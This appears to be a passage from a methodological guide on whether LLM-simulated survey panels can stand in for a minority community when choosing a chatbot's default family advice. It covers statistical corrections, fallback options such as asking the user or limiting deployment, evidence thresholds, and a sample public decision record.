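| Full correction | 7% to 19% | Down 32% to 43% |
| Tuned correction | 3% to 5% | Up 1% to 7% |

Without correction, all four ways of generating answers did worse on average than a baseline that used people's previous-day diets for the first question and random answers for the other two. Full correction made the 100 real answers worth only 57 to 68 real answers. Tuned correction made them worth 114 at best. The multipliers averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, so the results depended mostly on the real answers.

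A correction for the whole population can also increase the error for one part of it. On the diet question, the tuned correction reduced the error in six of the seven subgroups that Krsteski and colleagues report, but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. If the designer corrected a synthetic panel of all users with 1,000 answers from A and B, the error for C could rise in the same way, so the correction for C should use answers from C's own members.

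Rectification changes only the estimate. The synthetic members still prefer X by 65% to 35%, so a designer who trains the chatbot on their choices will reintroduce the error. Rectification also can't help if the people who replied are unrepresentative. Tigre and Souto tested a related correction by hiding some of the real answers in their data. When the chance of replying depended only on recorded traits, the 95% intervals contained the true figure about 95% of the time. When it depended on the answer itself, they contained the true figure at most 4% of the time.

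For C, the designer should drop the panel and use the 50 answers, which give an estimate of 22% support for X, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

### When no stand-in passes

If the designer doesn't yet have those 50 answers and every stand-in has failed, there are still five options. Each costs C's members something.

| Choice | Main cost to members of C | A poor choice when |
|---|---|---|
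| Ask the user | An extra step, and a question they may not feel free to answer on a shared phone | They need help at once |
| Offer both replies | Longer and less definite advice, part of which they don't want | Only one action is possible |
| Use a cautious default | Many may get a reply they wouldn't choose | Nobody knows which mistake is worse |
| Limit deployment | They go without a service that other people have | They have nowhere else to turn |
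| Delay until an own sample exists | The same loss, until somebody collects the answers | The chatbot already serves them |

For family advice, asking the user is usually best, and the chatbot can offer both replies if the user doesn't answer. It should vary which comes first, since many people will read only that one. With the user's permission, the chatbot can also remember the answer, so that members of C don't have to explain themselves every time.

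A cautious default is the reply whose mistakes do the least harm, which may not be the one most members prefer. Suppose the designer has the estimate that 22% of members prefer X. Giving everyone Y then does less harm overall, unless wrongly giving Y is more than about three and a half times as bad as wrongly giving X. If 33% prefer X, the top of the margin of error, that threshold drops to about twice as bad. Sending someone to confide in a violent relative could easily be more than twice as bad as advising someone else to think alone first. A safer reply might suggest talking to a trusted person and let the user decide who that is.

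Limiting deployment means the chatbot declines some requests or passes them to a person. It could give C's members general information about family disputes but refer questions about leaving home to a local advice service. That protects them only if the service exists and offers help in their language. The company also needs a way to apply the limit without using names or accents to guess who belongs to C.

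Delay is reasonable for a new feature, but for a chatbot already in use it leaves the current default, Reply X, in place. The company should switch the default to asking while it recruits the community's own sample, and it should set a deadline, because otherwise nobody has much reason to finish.

### How much evidence a decision needs

The evidence for a stand-in should be stronger when a mistake does more damage and when the person affected can't undo it. Kutzner and colleagues ask for more evidence as the use of synthetic samples moves from exploration, to replacing people in a comparison, to forecasting behaviour. For forecasting behaviour or allocating resources between groups, they want the samples tested against what people in those groups actually did, since survey answers are often a poor guide to behaviour.

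| Decision | Can C's members undo a mistake? | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting questions to ask C | Yes, by changing the questions | No accuracy test, provided real members answer afterwards |
| A default for family advice lasting a few weeks | Usually, by asking for different advice | Better results than the current default on several hidden groups, and review by members |
| A lasting default | Only if they notice it | An own sample recruited by more than one route |
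| Choosing which families a welfare office visits | No | Records of real outcomes for C, and a process that gives C a say in the decision |

The necessary sample size also depends on the decision. Fifty answers are enough to show that most of C prefers Y, because 22% is far below 50% even after allowing for the margin of error. Estimating the share to within 2.5 points would take about 1,000 people, but the extra precision wouldn't change the default. The designer would do better to spend the money on finding members the first round missed, or on asking about other kinds of advice.

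### A record for C

Whatever the designer chooses, a short public record lets C's members see whose judgment the company used and challenge it. Kutzner and colleagues offer a 12-item checklist for studies that use synthetic samples. It covers the intended use, the human data, the model version, and who ran the tests and any financial ties they have. Kutzner and colleagues disclose that a company that sells synthetic audiences employs some of them and paid for the others' time.

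The company should publish the record in C's language as well as its own. In the running example, it might look like this.

| Entry | Record, 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide which advice comes first when a user has said they belong to C and hasn't answered the question about involving their family. The company will not use this estimate to train models, describe C to other people or make decisions about benefits. |
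| Source | Fifty adult members of C, who gave their own preferences. Twenty-five came through a religious association, and two of them preferred X. Twenty-five came through advertisements, and nine of them preferred X. |
| Rejected source | A synthetic panel. Its figure for the same 50 people was 42 points too high. The company keeps the model version and prompts on file. |
| Estimate and error | 22% prefer X, with a margin of about 11 points from sampling alone. The gap between the two recruitment routes suggests that the real uncertainty is larger. The sample is too small for separate estimates by age or gender. |
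| Decision | The chatbot gives both kinds of advice and puts family involvement first, unless the user mentions fear or violence at home. |
| Authority | The company made this decision. The 50 members supplied evidence and did not approve the result on C's behalf. C's elected council has not voted on it. |
| Testing | The company's own staff ran the tests. No outside body has checked them. |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, or earlier if the company changes the model, the prompt or either reply. After that, the chatbot gives both kinds of advice in random order until the company has new answers from C. |
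| Objections | Anyone in C can object in the chat, by telephone or through the council, in C's language. A named employee replies within 14 days. The council can suspend the default while the company reviews an objection. |
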